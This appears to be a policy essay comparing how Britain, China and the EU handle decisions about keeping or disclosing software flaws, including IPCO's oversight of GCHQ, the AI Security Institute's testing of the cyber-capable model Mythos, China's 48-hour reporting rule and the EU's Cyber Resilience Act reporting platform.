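Decisions to keep software flaws secret can each be reasonable but together create a large risk. Suppose an agency keeps 40 flaws, and each has a 1% chance of getting out and causing serious damage within a year. A board that considers them one at a time sees a small risk in each case. But if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes serious damage is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%. The VEP charter has the same weakness, since its questions are about one flaw at a time.

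IPCO also wanted GCHQ to keep ministers better informed, and expected it to send the Foreign Secretary a yearly report on the process. In 2020 the inspectors told GCHQ to improve its records. A year later they found that the records contained everything needed to review a decision afterwards, according to IPCO's *Annual Report 2021*.

GCHQ runs the process for the whole government. In January 2022, IPCO's inspectors asked how it made sure that the process covered flaws that other public bodies find or buy, according to the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2022*. Otherwise, a British police force that bought a sealed tool for opening phones, as the FBI did in 2016, might escape review.

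Regulations gave IPCO's oversight of the process a legal basis in December 2022. An unrelated dispute suggests why that could matter. In July 2024 the Foreign Secretary refused to give IPCO documents connected with certain intelligence authorisations, the first time a public authority had refused it a document. The commissioner formally requested them under his power to compel disclosure, and a new Foreign Secretary provided them in September, according to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025).

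IPCO has also found security lapses. When it asked GCHQ and MI5, the domestic security service, to review their laptops, tablets and USB sticks, both found that a considerable number were unaccounted for. Some of the missing devices may have held top secret material, although most were encrypted or required a PIN. IPCO did not suggest that any held exploits, but an agency that loses track of its devices could also lose exploits.

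The British public gets IPCO's opinion of the process but very few facts to check it against. The 2021 and 2022 reports do not include the number of flaws that GCHQ disclosed or kept. Americans have one year's count of disclosures but no outside assessment of the decisions.

IPCO took on the Equities Process and several other duties without extra money, and the Home Secretary cut its funding by about 4% for 2025–26. IPCO warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections. Its 2024 report does not list the Equities Process among the key issues at the front.

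### The AI Security Institute and Mythos

Britain's main tester of advanced AI models, the AI Security Institute, is part of the science department, not GCHQ, though it works with the NCSC. In tests, the institute found that Mythos Preview could exploit poorly defended systems, and it referred organisations to the NCSC for help with basic security.

The institute was also involved in British companies' efforts to get the model. Crowdfund Insider's *UK Government in Discussions with Anthropic for Limited Access to Claude Mythos* (2026) described talks about supervised early access through the institute, especially for financial firms. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported that Pip White, Anthropic's head for northern Europe, said on 16 April that British financial institutions would get Mythos within a week. It is unclear whether the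 institute helped choose them.

On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first, although similar American organisations had access. This had not happened with an Anthropic model before, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which drew on a Financial Times report. Anthropic had not publicly explained the decision. British officials worried about growing protectionism among American companies, but a government spokesperson said the institute had recently tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

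Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had reviewed them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said the institute would keep its pre-release access to models, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026).

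This arrangement avoids much of the conflict of interest, partly because Britain has little power over access. A British official who wanted to keep Mythos from a router maker to protect a GCHQ exploit would need help from Anthropic or Washington. The institute is evidence that a civilian body can test these models competently, but weak evidence of how such a body would behave if it could decide who gets them.

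The institute also found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. A router maker left off an American list may therefore be able to download a comparable model after about half a year, and so may the people attacking its routers. If the gap keeps shrinking, an agency will gain less by delaying a company's access, but an agency that grants access fairly will also have less time to help defenders.

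### China's 48-hour rule

Since September 2021, companies that make software or network equipment for the Chinese market have had to report a newly discovered flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. They must describe its technical characteristics, and must report it even if they have no patch and nobody is exploiting it. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* adds that the rules prohibit disclosing flaws to foreign entities other than the product's maker.

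The text requires makers to report flaws and only encourages independent researchers to do so, but in practice researchers also face pressure to report. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used software component, and told the volunteers who maintained it. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to it as well.

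China's industry ministry can use such reports to press makers to fix flaws and to warn Chinese users. But a 2023 study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, found that the ministry also shares reports from its database with China's national emergency response centre for computer security. The centre shares them with partners, including a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, a civilian spy agency that runs many of China's hacking operations. The Record's *Vulnerability laws create 'bug bounties with Chinese characteristics'*, based on an interview with Cary, describes this as sharing flaws with state-sponsored hackers.

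The study relies largely on what Chinese organisations have published about their own partnerships, so it is strong evidence that the spy agency can get the reports, but weaker evidence of what the agency does with them. A partner might get only a summary, or get the report after the patch. Nobody appears to have publicly traced a flaw from a company's report to a particular break-in that the agency's hackers carried out before a patch was available.

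Other sources are more definite. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, states as fact that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that Chinese hackers' growing use of zero-days probably reflected the reporting rule. The timing fits, but Chinese agencies were also investing in hacking in other ways, so the rule may not have caused the increase.

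Leaked files from i-Soon, a Chinese security company, suggest that flaws also reach the authorities through hacking contests. In one chat, employees discussed a request to the Ministry of Public Security, the main police agency, for zero-days found at the Tianfu Cup contest (Insurance Journal, 2025). Winnona DeSombre Bernsen, an Atlantic Council fellow who studied the logs, called the contest a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry. The files don't concern the 48-hour rule, but they make it more plausible that Chinese agencies collect flaws wherever researchers find them.

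The Ministry of State Security very probably sees some reported flaws before software makers fix them, but how often it uses them is unknown. China requires companies to hand over flaws they are trying to fix, whereas the VEP's board mostly considers flaws that US agencies found or bought.

AI makes that difference more important. A company that scans its products with a model like Mythos may find hundreds of flaws in a month. If it sells those products in China, the rule would require it to report each flaw within 48 hours. If it found flaws faster than it could patch them, it would be giving the Chinese government a long list of unpatched flaws, including some in products that American hospitals use, and these could reach Chinese hackers. It is unclear how fully foreign companies comply with the rule.

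### The EU's reporting platform

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also requires makers to report flaws, but only those that someone is already exploiting. The duty began on 11 September 2026 and covers hardware and software sold in the EU, according to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026). Makers must report severe security incidents too.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs the online platform, according to its *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*. Each report goes to ENISA and a national computer security response team at the same time, according to Sorena, a compliance company. For a European maker, this is the team in its home country. The team normally passes the report to its counterparts in other EU countries where the product is available.

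itcko's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gives deadlines of 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for the main notification and 14 days for a final report. The 14 days start when a patch or workaround is available. Suppose a router maker learns at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 that criminals are exploiting a flaw in its product.

| Step | Deadline in the EU | What the maker must provide |
|---|---|---|
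| Early warning | 9 a.m., Tuesday 2 March | That someone is exploiting a flaw, and where in the EU the product is sold |
| Main notification | 9 a.m., Thursday 4 March | The general nature of the flaw and the exploit, and any protective steps |
| Final report, if the patch comes out on 20 March | 3 April | A description of the flaw, its severity and the patch |

In China the maker would have to describe the flaw's technical characteristics by 3 March. In the EU it could wait until after the patch to give a detailed description, and it would not have to report the flaw if nobody was exploiting it.

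Even so, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter in October 2023 that the draft law would give many government agencies a running list of unpatched flaws. Intelligence services might use the list for spying, and hackers might steal it. The experts asked the EU to ban the use of reported flaws for intelligence, surveillance or attack, and to let makers wait to report a flaw until a fix was available.

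Legislators kept the 24-hour deadline, and the final reporting rules do not appear to contain the ban. The rules let a national team delay passing a report to other countries for good security reasons, such as when the maker is still preparing a patch. In the most sensitive cases, ENISA at first gets only an outline. A separate European Commission act sets out when teams may withhold reports.

These safeguards reduce the number of people who know about an unpatched flaw, but the first national team still gets the report, so the flaw's protection from spies depends on that team's country. A team that shares staff or offices with an intelligence service is a greater risk than one in a civilian ministry. The EU leaves national security largely to its members.

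Limiting reports to exploited flaws is a stronger protection because it keeps most flaws that would be valuable to spies off the platform. But a report could still help a spy agency. Suppose a European spy service is exploiting the router, and the maker notices the break-ins without knowing who is responsible and reports them within 24 hours. If the national team tells the spy service, the service can remove its tools before the patch comes out and victims start looking for them. A ban on using reports for attack might not clearly cover such a warning.

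The platform opened on time, according to *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026) from cyberresilienceact.eu, an unofficial guide to the law. By early December, neither ENISA nor the Commission appeared to have published how many reports had been filed or how often national teams had withheld one. No misuse by an intelligence service has come to light, but the platform had been open for only three months, and outsiders would struggle to detect misuse.

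### Limiting the conflict or renaming it

| | Britain | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of a flaw | Intelligence agencies, and other departments as required | Industry ministry, national response centre and very probably the Ministry of State Security | A national response team and ENISA, then usually teams in other EU countries |
| Who decides | Panels inside GCHQ, with NCSC officials usually in the chair | No public procedure | The maker has to fix the flaw; the national team decides how soon to pass on the report |
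| Who reviews the decision | IPCO | No known outside reviewer | No known reviewer of use by intelligence services |
| What is known of results | Inspectors' findings, but no totals | Almost nothing from official sources | No published totals by early December 2026 |

China's example shows the risk of giving decisions about software flaws to a civilian department. Companies report flaws to an industry ministry that does not run the country's main hacking operations, yet a spy agency very probably sees some of the reports. Moving these decisions out of an intelligence agency limits the conflict only if the agency also loses its access to the reports and its influence over the decisions. Otherwise, the civilian department becomes another source of flaws for government hackers.

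Restricting information works better, as the EU's narrower duty shows, because an agency cannot misuse a report it never gets. But even the general description in the EU's main notification might give an agency with its own AI model enough of a hint to find the flaw.

Having separate staff also helps for the same reason, as long as officials like those at the AI Security Institute do not know which flaws GCHQ keeps. The NCSC's officials need to know so they can argue for disclosing the flaws. Putting the NCSC's officials in charge of the Equity Board strengthens the case for defence inside GCHQ but does not make the board independent.

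Outside review makes bias harder to hide, though it does not remove the conflict either. IPCO found weaknesses in GCHQ's process that the public would not otherwise have known about, and GCHQ fixed at least its record-keeping. An American inspector with similar access could check decisions about both software flaws and AI models, but would need enough money to do so regularly.

A ban on using reported flaws for attack would be hard to enforce without such an inspector. But it would give the inspector a clear rule to apply, and officials a reason to refuse when a colleague asked for a report. A general preference for disclosure, which both GCHQ and the White House have announced, is much less useful because an agency can nearly always argue that a particular flaw is an exception.

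For Gold Eagle, this means the Treasury's leading role offers little protection by itself. If a bank reports a router flaw, it matters more whether the NSA's hackers can see the report before the maker releases a patch. A rule that kept the report from them until the patch is out, with an outside inspector checking who had opened it, would protect router owners more than putting a different department in charge.
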